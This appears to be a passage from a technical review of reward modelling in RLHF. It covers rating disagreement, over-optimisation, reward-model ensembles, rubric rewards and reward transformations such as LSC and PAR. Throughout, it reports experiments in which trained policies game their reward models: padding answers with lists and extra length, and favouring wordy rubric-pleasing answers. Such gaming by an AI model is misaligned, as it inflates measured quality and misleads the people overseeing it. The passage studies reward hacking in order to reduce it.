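How developers handle disagreement can change a trained model considerably. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to gender-related prompts on a five-point scale. They collected 5,475 toxicity ratings of 1,761 prompt-response pairs, about three per pair. Across the five qualities rated, raters disagreed on about 85% of pairs.

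The team then built five training sets from the toxicity ratings and used direct preference optimization to fine-tune seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on each set. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the tuned models' responses. The table gives the average change in toxicity from the untuned models.

| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
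| Average the ratings, rounded to the nearest point | −0.229 |
| Take the majority's rating | −0.158 |
| Take the first rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only pairs on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating produced a 53% larger drop than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information and that discarding it weakens training. But the training sets probably differed in size. If raters disagreed on about 85% of pairs, requiring full agreement would have left around 260 pairs, which could explain most of that method's poor result.

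Averaging is a fairer comparison with majority voting, since both reduce a pair's ratings to one label. Averaging did much better than majority voting and almost as well as keeping every rating, so keeping each person's rating separate seems to have added little. The benefit may come from preserving the strength of people's opinions, because an average reflects how strongly the dissenting raters felt, while a majority vote ignores them.

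How the team combined the ratings affected toxicity more than whose ratings it used. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's, less than half the difference between keeping every rating and taking the majority's. These results cover only toxicity, as scored by one automated judge. A less toxic model doesn't necessarily treat the raters' differing views more fairly, and the team didn't ask the raters what they thought of the trained models.

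### Missing group labels

Many preference datasets don't record who made each comparison. Gölz and colleagues point out that unlabelled people can't be sorted into groups if each supplies only one comparison. Recording basic demographics only partly solves this, because people in the same demographic group often disagree. In Ali and colleagues' data, agreement on toxicity within each group was between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

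Developers can collect several comparisons from each person and group people by their choices. Brodkey and colleagues also note that services with user accounts already have information such as settings and custom instructions. Using this information to infer someone's group raises privacy questions, and a wrong inference could give that person responses meant for somebody else.

Without any labels, a reward model can still estimate how much people disagree about a response. Siththaranjan and colleagues' method, distributional preference learning, gives each response a distribution of scores instead of a single number. They trained it on Anthropic's comparisons. Raters had judged half of these for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, but the training data didn't show which was which. They tested it on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training.

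An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful response on 25.1% of these prompts. Using a low percentile of each response's score distribution as the reward cut this to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. In effect, the low percentile gives priority to whichever viewpoint rates a response worst, without identifying who holds it. The test used 2023 reward models and did not train a policy. Its disagreement came from two sets of instructions to raters, not from two groups of people.

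### Comparing strength of preference

The opening example assumes that a value of 5 for one person is five times a value of 1 for another, which neither person's choices establish. Gölz and colleagues put everyone's values on a scale from 0 to 1, which caps the gap between best and worst at 1 whether a person cares deeply or hardly at all. Ratings have a similar problem. Men in Ali and colleagues' study rated the same responses 18% less toxic than women did, but it is impossible to tell from the ratings whether the men saw less harm or used the scale differently.

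Taking the minimum across group reward models also has the offset problem described for ensembles, since the group that appears worst off may just have the lowest offset. Subtracting each group's reward for a reference response removes the offsets, but the choice of reference then determines which group counts as worst off. If the reference is a refusal, a group that already likes refusals will appear to gain little from a good answer.

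Supporters reply that no method avoids these comparisons. Counting every vote equally also sets how much one person's preference counts against another's, regardless of what either has at stake. In the college example, few people would doubt that missing out on financial aid matters more than reading an extra paragraph. When a case is less clear, a developer can try several plausible scales and check whether the chosen response changes. In the table above, B has a higher average value than A as long as the smaller group values B at more than 1.5, so the developer doesn't need to know whether the right figure is 3 or 5.

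### Noise in the worst-off group's reward

Small groups supply fewer comparisons, so their reward models make larger errors. With independent comparisons, a group that supplies 100 has errors about ten times as large as one that supplies 10,000. Taking the minimum then tends to select the group whose reward is most wrong. Even if ten groups value a response equally and their reward models have independent, normally distributed errors of the same size, the lowest of the ten scores will be about 1.5 standard deviations too low on average. Brodkey and colleagues' guarantee has the same weakness, because its error term grows as a group's share of the data shrinks.

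A moderately negative $\alpha$ in Park and colleagues' formula reduces the problem because every group keeps some influence. Developers can also pull a small group's scores toward the whole population's until the group has supplied enough data to justify a difference. Srewa and colleagues' running average smooths out brief fluctuations, but it can't correct a reward model that consistently underestimates how well a group is served.

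Weights that change can add noise. In *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge travel plans for groups of two to eight people and decide, as it scored each plan, how much each person should count. They then reworded and reordered the plans without changing their content. With two people, changes in the judge's weights typically moved a plan's score by 2.6% of the standard deviation of the scores, and with eight people by 14.4%. Zheng and colleagues remove this source of noise by fixing each person's weight from the request, before the judge sees any plan. A developer can still give more weight to the person who stands to lose most, as long as the wording of a plan can't change that weight.

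## Are reward errors concentrated at high scores and shared between models?

Levelling off high scores is worthwhile only if they are less reliable than lower ones, and an ensemble of reward models helps only if the models make different mistakes.

| | Models make different errors | Models make the same errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors grow at high scores | Levelling off and ensembles both help | Levelling off helps, an ensemble does not remove the errors |
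| Errors are the same size at every score | An ensemble helps, levelling off mostly discards information | The developer needs new comparisons or a better reward model |

A reward model's highest scores tend to be too high even when it is equally accurate everywhere, but that alone doesn't justify flattening them. Suppose quality and error are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 3 and 1. Each extra point of measured reward brings 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75, points of quality on average. A response that scores 4 points above the mean is overrated by 1 point on average, but it is still better on average than one that scores 3 points above the mean. Flattening is justified only if errors grow so much near the top that a higher score brings little or no extra quality.

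### Replacing people with a gold reward model

Measuring how quality changes during training takes a very large number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. They used it to label pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of those labels. They optimised a policy against one of the smaller models and scored its responses with the gold model. The gold score defines quality in this setting, so they could measure quality as often as they liked.

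The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the small model's score kept climbing. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, two formulas fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}k} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = a/(2b)$ for best-of-$k$ and at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, for illustration, best-of-$k$ peaks at $d = 2.5$, which is a KL divergence of 6.25, or about 1,400 draws. At twice that distance, $d = 5$, the whole gain is gone. The team chose the best-of-$k$ formula using data up to $k = 1{,}000$ and then tested its predictions up to $k = 60{,}000$.

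Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so they withstood more optimisation. Policy size mattered less than one might expect, since policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold score at almost the same KL divergence.

Independent bell-curve errors can't produce the eventual fall in quality, because under those errors quality would rise whenever measured reward did. Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute most of the fall to responses unlike those the reward model learned from, such as answers so long that extra length no longer improves them.

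So errors get worse as optimisation continues. But a heavily trained policy writes responses that are both high-scoring and unfamiliar, and these experiments don't show which property makes the score unreliable. If unfamiliarity is the cause, a transformation that flattens all high scores also penalises familiar responses that deserve their high scores.

The pattern also appears in methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to results from these methods, with GPT-4's win rates in place of the gold score. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. A correction for length changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence but did not reduce over-optimisation.

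In the gold-model experiments, a KL penalty worked like early stopping. It halted the policy sooner but did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. Gao, Schulman and Hilton warn that this result may depend on their settings. They expected more from retraining the reward model on fresh labels. If a developer does this before each of $m$ equal stages that together cover the same distance $d$, their formula predicts an extra gold reward of $b\,d \log m$. They did not test this prediction, which assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay constant and that distances add up across stages.

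### What a synthetic judge cannot show

Scoring answers with a gold model can't reveal the gold model's own mistakes. Suppose people tend to overrate confident answers. The gold model learns this bias from people, the small models learn it from the gold model, and the policy learns it from a small model. The gold score then rises as the policy's answers become more confident, even if they are no better.

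The design therefore measures how badly small reward models copy a large one. Gao, Schulman and Hilton say its main limitation is that it leaves out the gap between the labels and what people want. They also warn that the results might not carry over to real training because reward models are substantially correlated. Their small models and their gold model all came from the GPT-3 family, so they probably shared some errors that the experiment did not detect.

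### Ensembles tested against a gold model

Coste and colleagues used the same design with open models to test ensembles. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the gold model had 7 billion, and each ensemble had five reward models with different random seeds. In half of the experiments, they flipped 25% of the gold model's labels to imitate disagreement between human raters.

Best-of-$k$ sampling used up to 12,500 responses per prompt. Ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models raised the final gold score over that of a single model by about 30% when the labels were clean and by up to about 75% when they were noisy. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no over-optimisation in either case, but the mean over-optimised when the labels were noisy.

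In PPO without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it, so they needed the small KL weight mentioned earlier. The table shows how often the gold model preferred the ensemble's responses to those from a single reward model when the labels were noisy.

| Reward model size and method | Mean | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 7 million, best-of-12,500 | 57.7% | 61.3% |
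| 1.3 billion, best-of-12,500 | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| 7 million, PPO | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion, PPO | 56.2% | 63.1% |

The penalty helped more in PPO than in best-of-$k$, probably because PPO moves the policy further, into regions where the reward models disagree. With noisy labels, the variance between the reward models' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their mean, but only by about 20% when it trained with the penalty.

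Some errors were clearly specific to individual models. The five reward models had similar losses on held-out comparisons, yet some led to over-optimisation in best-of-$k$ and others didn't. The model with the highest loss was among those that didn't.

However, random label flips are close to a best case for ensembles because they contain no pattern that every model could learn. Real raters may share a liking for long or agreeable answers, which every model could learn. The printed examples also show a weakness in the answers themselves. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a policy trained on a single reward model repeated several times that the airport was "a major hub". The policy trained with the variance penalty avoided most of the repetition, but it placed the airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is a short distance to the south. It is unclear how much the gold score,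 which was meant to measure quality, penalised that mistake.

### Ensembles trained on human comparisons

To vary how much their reward models differed, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each one five times on human preferences, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. One kind of ensemble combined five reward models with different pretraining seeds, and the other combined five that came from the same pretrained model but had different fine-tuning seeds.

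The 3-billion-parameter models were almost equally accurate on ordinary comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, averaging 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 summaries, they picked the same one only 40% of the time, compared with 57% for models with the same pretraining.

The next table gives results for summaries. The first column is the win rate against the base policy after best-of-64 selection with 3-billion-parameter reward models. The other columns give the average score after PPO with a KL weight of 0.01, for three sizes of reward model. A larger T5 reward model judged the summaries, and the ensembles used the mean of their members' rewards.

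| Training reward | Best-of-64 win rate | PPO, 220 million | PPO, 770 million | PPO, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | −1.78 | 1.43 | 1.73 |
| Five fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% | −1.31 | 1.56 | 2.36 |
| Five pretraining seeds | 90.0% | −0.82 | 2.04 | 2.37 |

Ensembles with varied pretraining did best in every column, but at the largest size their advantage in PPO was negligible. They also did not protect the policy when the reward models were small. With the smallest models and a KL weight of 0.1, the policy trained with this ensemble scored −0.37. Lowering the weight to 0.01 let the policy move further from the base policy, and its score dropped to −0.82.

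Another set of their measurements shows roughly how much error is specific to one model. When a 3-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, its own average score rose by 2.21 compared with a single draw. The rise was 1.96 when scored by models with the same pretraining but a different fine-tuning seed, and 1.68 when scored by models with different pretraining as well. So about 11% of the apparent gain disappeared in the first case and about 24% in the second. The remaining 76% is a mixture of real improvement and errors that all the models share, and comparing reward models can't separate the two.

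To look for shared errors, the team examined the text of the responses. In the dialogue task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the human comparisons were lists. After PPO against the ensemble with varied pretraining, roughly 50% of responses were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. When the reward instead favoured factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which reduces the risk of factual mistakes. All the reward models gave higher scores for these changes, so there was no disagreement to penalise.

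### Why the two ensemble studies reach different conclusions

Coste and colleagues conclude that ensembles can effectively counter over-optimisation, while Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that they reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. The results are compatible because Coste and colleagues' experiment could only detect departures from the gold model. If the gold model had also given lists high scores, a policy that wrote only lists would have counted as a success.

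The two studies also disagree about how to combine scores. Coste and colleagues got the best protection from taking the minimum and from penalizing variance, especially with noisy labels. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the choice made little difference and that the mean was usually best or close to it. In best-of-64 with varied pretraining and the largest reward models, the mean had a win rate of 90.0% and the minimum 88.3%. A cautious rule helps when one model is badly wrong, which random label flips may make more likely.

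The second study's judge, the larger T5 model, was not independent either, because it was trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles. Eisenstein and colleagues found more reward hacking in PPO when they instead used PaLM-2-Large, which was not trained on those comparisons. The ensembles still did better than single models under both judges.

An older result also suggests that disagreement is a poor guide to error when models have a common origin. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), Gleave and Irving found in 2022 that the uncertainty estimates of an ensemble of language reward models were only weakly related to the models' errors. Collecting labels where the ensemble was most uncertain worked no better than collecting them at random. Gleave and Irving attributed this partly to the models being fine-tuned from the same language model.

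*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if a reward is close enough to the gold reward on the base policy's responses, the gain from training on it carries over to the gold reward. It then derives how fast an ensemble's average converges as models are added. But averaging keeps the errors that the models share, so these results give no reason to expect an ensemble to remove a shared bias toward lists.

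Penalising unfamiliar responses doesn't require reward models to disagree. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) does this in best-of-$k$, assuming that a reward model is accurate only for responses typical of the policy. It subtracts a penalty from the reward that is meant to be small for typical responses and large for atypical ones. In principle, this could lower a score that every reward model gets wrong. It would also lower the score of an original and excellent answer, an objection that applies to penalising disagreement too.

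### Errors among the best responses

*Chasing the Tail* works out what a ranking error costs at different points on the scale. Suppose that the true rewards of the base policy's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the reward model gives out the same set of scores, possibly to the wrong responses. The KL divergence then depends only on $\beta$. If $g(u)$ is the true reward of the response that the model scores $u$, the trained policy's win rate against the base policy is

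$$\frac{\int_0^1 g(u)\, e^{u/\beta}\, du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\, du}.$$

The factor $e^{u/\beta}$ gives mistakes at the top of the ranking far more weight than mistakes lower down. The table shows the formula's results for reward models that reverse the order of one group of responses and rank everything else correctly. The last column is for a model that gives the top 30% of responses the same score of 0.7, as a hard cap would.

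| β | All correct | Worst 30% reversed | Best 30% reversed | Best 30% tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.2% | 57.9% | 57.6% | 56.2% |
| 0.1 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 77.5% | 78.8% |
| 0.01 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 71.0% | 84.5% |

Reversing the ranking of the worst responses does almost no harm. Reversing the ranking of the best ones makes the win rate rise and then fall as $\beta$ shrinks, just as the gold score did. With the cap, the win rate never falls, and at $\beta = 0.01$ it is 13.5 points higher than with the reversed ranking and 14.5 points lower than with the correct one. Whether the cap is worth using therefore depends on how likely the top of the ranking is to be badly wrong.

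The theorem shows that errors at high scores do the most harm, but not that errors are more common there. *Chasing the Tail* measured this for rubrics, the lists of criteria described earlier, by comparing their choices with GPT-4.1's on pairs of responses from a stronger model, Qwen3-8B, and a weaker one, Qwen3-8B-Base.

| Rubrics | Agreement on stronger model's pairs | Agreement on weaker model's pairs |
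|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| Refined with four pairs of very good responses | 49.2% | 68.9% |

The large gap between the columns overstates how unreliable high scores are. The test counted ties as wrong, and a short list of yes-or-no criteria often gives two good responses the same total. A tie is much less harmful than a reversal, as the previous table shows. Any judge also finds it harder to choose between two good responses than between a good one and a bad one. The test used rubrics, so the result may not apply to a Bradley-Terry reward model, which rarely gives exact ties.

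Refining the rubrics using varied, very good responses raised the trained policy's win rate against Qwen3-8B on medical prompts from 21.7% to 34.4%. In longer runs the refined rubrics delayed over-optimisation, which still appeared late in training. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, so, as in the gold-model experiments, the judge's own errors would go undetected.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example of such a blind spot. It describes a model trained on medical prompts, with a strong verifier checking answers against the rubric. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then compared the trained model with the base model. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without it preferred the base model on 78.4%. The rubric rewarded complete coverage but did too little to penalise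 wordiness, irrelevance and factual drift.

This is the clearest recent example of a shared error. Three models from three companies can all apply a rubric correctly and still favour the worse answer because the rubric is flawed. Similarly, every reward model trained on the same biased comparisons could learn their bias, whatever its pretraining.

### How DeepSeek limited preference rewards

Published accounts of large training runs rarely explain how developers deal with these errors. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes the training of DeepSeek's reasoning model, is an exception. For mathematics, code and logic, DeepSeek used rules to check answers and avoided learned reward models because it had seen them lead to reward hacking in large-scale training. For general requests, it used learned reward models for helpfulness and safety, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second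 stage of reinforcement learning. It found that training for more steps with the preference reward could lead to reward hacking.

DeepSeek had already tried to reduce errors in the helpfulness model's training data. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair of responses four times, in random order, to cancel any preference for the first or second position. The team kept 66,000 pairs with a clear difference in score and made sure that preferred and rejected responses had similar lengths overall. Balancing length removes one error that every model trained on the data might otherwise share. Keeping only clear differences makes the labels more reliable, but probably gives the reward model less training in telling very good responses apart.

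The 400-step limit is a form of early stopping. It suggests that care with the data did not make the reward safe to optimise for long, but it does not show whether the errors were concentrated at high scores or would have differed between models. *DeepSeek-R1* dates from January 2025, and later models may need a different limit.

### An experiment that would settle it

Ensembles improve results because some errors belong to individual models, but the lists and rubrics show that other errors are shared. Errors also grow as a policy moves away from the base policy, which gives some support to levelling off the reward. The heavy-tail theorem of Kwa and colleagues shows how much damage rare, huge errors could do, but it can't establish how often current reward models make them. None of these experiments tested whether a current reward model trained on preferences is less reliable at high scores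 than at middling ones when the responses are equally familiar.

A direct test would need human judgements and a set of responses in which score and familiarity vary separately. A developer could train a policy on one reward model's raw scores, save responses throughout the run, and add strong responses from people and other language models that were not optimised against that reward model. The developer would then group pairs of responses by score and by familiarity, measured as probability under the base policy, and ask people which response in each pair is better, using experts for technical questions. With about 1,000 independent judgements per group, the developer could estimate a win rate to within roughly three percentage points.

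Comparing those win rates with the reward model's predicted probabilities would show where the predictions fail. Levelling off addresses the right problem if they fail at high scores even for familiar responses. If they fail mainly for unfamiliar responses, penalising unfamiliarity would lose less information than levelling off.

The developer could also use these pairs to test for shared errors, by scoring them with reward models that differ in fine-tuning seed, pretraining or training comparisons and checking whether the models fail on the same pairs. If models that differ only in pretraining fail on different pairs, a varied ensemble is worth its cost. If models fail on different pairs only when their training comparisons differ, the developer should spend the money on new data.

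## Does levelling off improve the goal or only steady the training?

Policies trained on LSC or PAR rewards have often outperformed policies trained on the raw reward. This may be because levelling off sets a better goal, since the policy gains less from inflated scores and more from fixing its poor responses. Or the goal may hardly matter, and the narrower range of rewards may help by making prediction easier for PPO's critic. When the critic predicts badly, the advantages are noisy, and the policy can deteriorate whatever the reward measures.

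The answer affects which developers should use these transformations. GRPO has no critic, and *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes GRPO and its variants as a standard part of training. If the benefit depends on the critic, it would be of little use to developers who train with GRPO, and those who use PPO could get it by improving the critic instead.

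The measured reward can help diagnose a failing run. In reward hacking, it rises while quality falls, so the optimisation is working but the goal is wrong. If both fall, which is usually called *collapse*, a wrong goal can't be the only cause, because the policy is getting worse even at what the reward measures.

### LSC at equal KL divergence

Wang and colleagues trained separate policies for helpfulness and harmlessness, using the same small PaLM 2 policy and T5 reward models as in their experiment on combining the two. They evaluated the results with two models that were not used to train the policies. The first was a larger T5 reward model fitted to the same preference data. A response counted as a win if this model scored it above the 85th percentile of the base policy's responses for helpfulness, or the 95th for harmlessness. The second, a mid-sized PaLM 2 model, compared each response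 with one from the base policy.

Under both judges, the LSC policies had higher win rates than the raw-reward policies at every KL divergence. The first judge's helpfulness test favours LSC because both use the 85th percentile as the reference reward, although Wang and colleagues report consistent results at other percentiles. The second judge's test does not have this bias.

Wang and colleagues trained policies with a range of $\beta$ values for each reward, ran each policy for 20,000 steps, and compared policies that had moved equally far from their starting point. The LSC policies' gains therefore don't come from weaker optimization.

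At roughly equal KL divergence, the LSC policy wrote fewer responses that the training reward model scored very low, and fewer that it scored very high, than the policy trained on the raw reward. This is hard to explain by a steadier critic alone, because a policy that optimized the raw reward more efficiently should produce more very high scores. LSC therefore seems to have changed the goal of training.

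Raw-reward policies also used two shortcuts much more often than LSC policies did. Those trained for helpfulness wrote lists, and those trained for harmlessness told the user to consult a professional. The measure of the second shortcut is less neutral, because Wang and colleagues detected it with a list of words, such as "therapist" and "lawyer", taken from a raw-reward policy's responses. They would have missed a shortcut that only LSC policies used.

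### Centring and bending

LSC subtracts a reference reward and then applies a log-sigmoid, which levels off at high values. Wang and colleagues tested each step separately on helpfulness. Subtracting the reference alone gave the same results as the raw reward. Applying the log-sigmoid alone, with zero as the reference for every prompt, did worse than the raw reward.

The first result is weak evidence against the idea that LSC works by reducing noise, since centring is a standard way to make policy updates less noisy. The evidence is weak because the critic takes the prompt as input and can learn each prompt's offset without centring. The second result shows that the bend has to be in the right place.

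Fu and colleagues found the same with the sigmoid. Without centring, it did substantially worse than PAR with just one reference response per prompt. Both rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a narrow range alone doesn't produce PAR's benefit. But this doesn't prove that PAR sets a better goal, because a badly placed sigmoid may leave the policy too little to learn from. *SHIFT* (2026) describes that failure in a video model trained without a critic. An uncentred sigmoid pushed most rewards close to 0 or 1, reward differences within each group nearly vanished, and training stalled.

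### PAR after one epoch

In the revised text of their study, Fu and colleagues compare PAR with the raw reward and seven other treatments of the reward or reward model. They trained Gemma2-2B with PPO for one epoch, and DeepSeek-V3 judged the results on two public benchmarks. The table omits ODIN and the penalty on large reward values, whose policies won no comparisons. Win rates are against the base policy and adjusted for length, and MT-Bench scores run from 0 to 10.

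| Training reward | Win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw reward | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Standardised by running mean and spread | 0.03% | 1.51 |
| Clipped | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| LSC | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| WARM | 60.7% | 4.73 |
| Min-max scaling | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

PAR came first on both measures, but min-max scaling, which is linear at any given moment, was close behind. Most of the improvement over the raw reward therefore didn't require a nonlinear transformation. Making the rewards smaller was enough for that, either because it helped the critic or because it made the KL penalty relatively stronger.

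The KL penalty may have affected this comparison, because its weight $\beta$ was only 0.005. Where a transformation has slope $s$, it acts like the raw reward with a KL weight of $\beta/s$. PAR therefore acted like the raw reward with a weight of 0.02 at the reference, 0.05 two points above it and 0.75 five points above it, while the raw reward's own weight stayed at 0.005. Wang and colleagues used weights of at least about 0.06 with raw rewards, so the penalty restrained Fu and colleagues' raw-reward policy much less.

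In a separate test, Fu and colleagues capped the raw reward, for example at 5, and found that lower caps reduced reward hacking. They take this as evidence that rewards should be bounded. But their stronger KL penalty, described earlier, had a similar effect without bounding the reward. Both changes limit how far training pushes the policy toward high scores.

Clipping failed completely, which is a problem for the critic explanation. If rewards are normally distributed, clipping them to within one standard deviation of the mean cuts their variance roughly in half, which should have made the critic's task easier. But the limits move with the running mean, so they rise as scores rise, and the policy can keep gaining from higher scores. Its responses ended up more than three times as long as the base policy's.

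### Why LSC did well in one study and poorly in the other

LSC did slightly worse than the policy it started from, with a win rate of 47.6%, although its MT-Bench score was nearly as good as that of min-max scaling. The KL weight may explain much of the difference from Wang and colleagues' results, because their lowest weight for LSC on helpfulness was about four times the 0.005 used in this comparison.

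Using the same $\beta$ also doesn't treat LSC and PAR equally. LSC pushes the policy harder because its curve is steeper than PAR's at every score, and its higher reference keeps the curve steep up to higher scores.

Another possible explanation is the critic, since LSC's rewards have no lower limit. The table isn't enough to separate the critic's effect from that of the difference in pressure, because Fu and colleagues did not report LSC at other KL weights.

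### Evidence about the critic and about high scores

Fu and colleagues found that the critic's loss was smaller and steadier with PAR than with the raw reward. Some of that difference comes from the smaller scale of the rewards. The loss is a squared error, so shrinking every reward to a tenth shrinks the loss to a hundredth, even if the critic's predictions are no more accurate relative to the rewards. A fairer measure would be the share of the variation in rewards that the critic predicts.

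They argue that large rewards lead to overly large advantages and aggressive updates. But their version of PPO rescales the advantages in each batch to a common spread before updating the policy, so large rewards can't enlarge an update through their size alone. If the critic causes the harm, it must do so by adding noise to the advantages.

Two further results suggest that PAR improves the goal. When Fu and colleagues continued training for a second epoch with the three best methods, the win rates for min-max scaling and WARM fell, while PAR's stayed high. Min-max scaling also keeps rewards between 0 and 1, so the range that the critic has to predict does not explain the difference, which probably comes from PAR's flat top.

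They also compared the reward model's predicted probability of beating the reference with the win rate according to DeepSeek-V3. The two rose together at first, but the relationship weakened above a probability of about 0.8. High scores therefore seem to be less reliable, as the case for levelling off assumes. However, these scores came from heavily trained policies, whose responses were probably also less familiar to the reward model. PAR's curve doesn't match this threshold especially well. Its slope at 0.8 is 0.16, still 64% of the maximum, so PAR keeps rewarding higher scores well after they become doubtful.

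### Four base models

Fu and colleagues then compared PAR with the raw reward on four base models, using Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and GPT-5-nano as the judge. Besides PPO and GRPO, they used A2C, an older algorithm that has a critic but, unlike PPO, doesn't limit the size of each update. The percentages in the table are win rates against the base policy.

| Base model | PPO (critic) | A2C (critic) | GRPO (no critic) |
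|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | Raw declined, PAR kept improving | Raw fell to 40%, PAR stayed near 74% | Both stable |
| Gemma2-9B | Raw fell to zero, PAR stable | Raw fell to zero, PAR improved modestly | Both declined slightly late on |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Raw collapsed, PAR stayed above 60% | Both stable | Raw fell from 68% to 52%, PAR ended near 62% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Both improved | Both stable, with little gain | Raw 84%, PAR 81% |

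The worst failures all involved a critic, which supports the critic explanation. But they began with reward hacking and collapsed only later. When Gemma2-2B was trained with A2C, the measured reward first rose from about 4.5 to 5.5 while the win rate fell, and then the reward dropped to about 1.7. Gemma2-9B and Llama followed the same order with PPO. Hacking may produce extreme scores that the critic has not learned to predict, and the critic's errors may then make the policy collapse. In that case, levelling off would prevent collapse by preventing the hacking that leads to it, and both explanations would be partly right.

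The raw reward never collapsed on Qwen3-4B-Base, so PAR had no collapse to prevent. Fu and colleagues suspect that the model's earlier training in reasoning made it less sensitive to the shape of the reward. The raw reward's three-point lead under GRPO is too small to interpret, because the test set had only 256 prompts and each win rate has a standard error of more than two points.

To check the automated judge, GPT-5-nano, two of the study's authors labelled 200 comparisons between responses from PAR policies and from the base policy. They chose the PAR response in 70.0% and 71.5% of cases, and GPT-5-nano chose it in 68.5%. They agreed with each other 78% of the time and with GPT-5-nano about 75%. These labels support the judge's overall win rate for PAR, but they don't confirm PAR's advantage over raw-reward policies, because the sample contained no responses from those policies.

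### Training without a critic

Fu and colleagues take PAR's smaller effect under GRPO as support for the critic explanation. But PAR should have a smaller effect under GRPO even if its whole benefit comes from setting a better goal, because GRPO divides by the spread of the group's rewards, which restores much of the difference between rewards that the sigmoid flattened.

Levelling off can still change the direction of some updates. Suppose four responses score 0, 1, 2 and 9 relative to the reference, and the 9 is an error. The mean is 3, so training encourages only the overrated response and discourages the other three. PAR turns the scores into 0.50, 0.73, 0.88 and nearly 1.00, with a mean of 0.78, so training now also encourages the response that scored 2. Dividing the original scores by their spread doesn't change which responses are above the mean.

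Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that such wrong signs are a common cause of reward hacking. They used Dr. GRPO, a variant that has no critic and doesn't divide by the spread. Their method gives less weight to a response if a small change in the reward model would flip the sign of its advantage, and in most of their tests it had a better win rate than the alternatives. Reward hacking can therefore occur without an unstable critic, and the partial protection that PAR gave Llama under GRPO must have come from something other than stabilizing a critic.

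An independent test of PAR under GRPO found only small gains. For *GEOALIGN*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on Anthropic's dialogue data and had another model, Qwen-MAX, score the results from 0 to 1.

| Task and model | Raw reward | PAR |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.835 | 0.849 |
| Dialogue, Qwen3-4B | 0.867 | 0.876 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-1.7B | 39.8 | 39.3 |
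| Mathematics, Qwen3-4B | 54.8 | 55.0 |

The mathematics rows give a rough idea of the noise. Answers there were either right or wrong, and with only two possible rewards, dividing by the spread gives practically the same advantages with or without PAR. The differences of 0.5 and 0.2 points must therefore be almost entirely chance. They are 1.2% and 0.3% of the raw-reward scores, compared with gains of 1.6% and 1.0% on dialogue, so the dialogue gains may be real but are uncertain.

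PAR also gave no consistent protection when the team corrupted 5% or 10% of the dialogue rewards by replacing them with the highest or lowest score already in the group. These errors are never larger than the ordinary differences between responses, so a curve that flattens extreme scores does little to reduce them.

### Steadying the critic without changing the reward

If the critic is the main problem, repairing it should give the raw reward most of PAR's benefit. Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, explain why variable rewards upset a critic. For a prompt with reward $R$ and prediction $V$, the average squared size of the critic's update is proportional to

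$$\big(V - \mathbb{E}[R]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(R).$$

As the predictions improve, the first term shrinks and the second makes up most of the loss. A prompt whose rewards have a standard deviation of 3 then contributes 100 times as much as one with a standard deviation of 0.3, although the critic may have nothing left to learn from either. PAR limits this imbalance by capping the standard deviation at 0.5. EasyPPO instead divides each prompt's critic loss by the standard deviation of its rewards, without changing the rewards.

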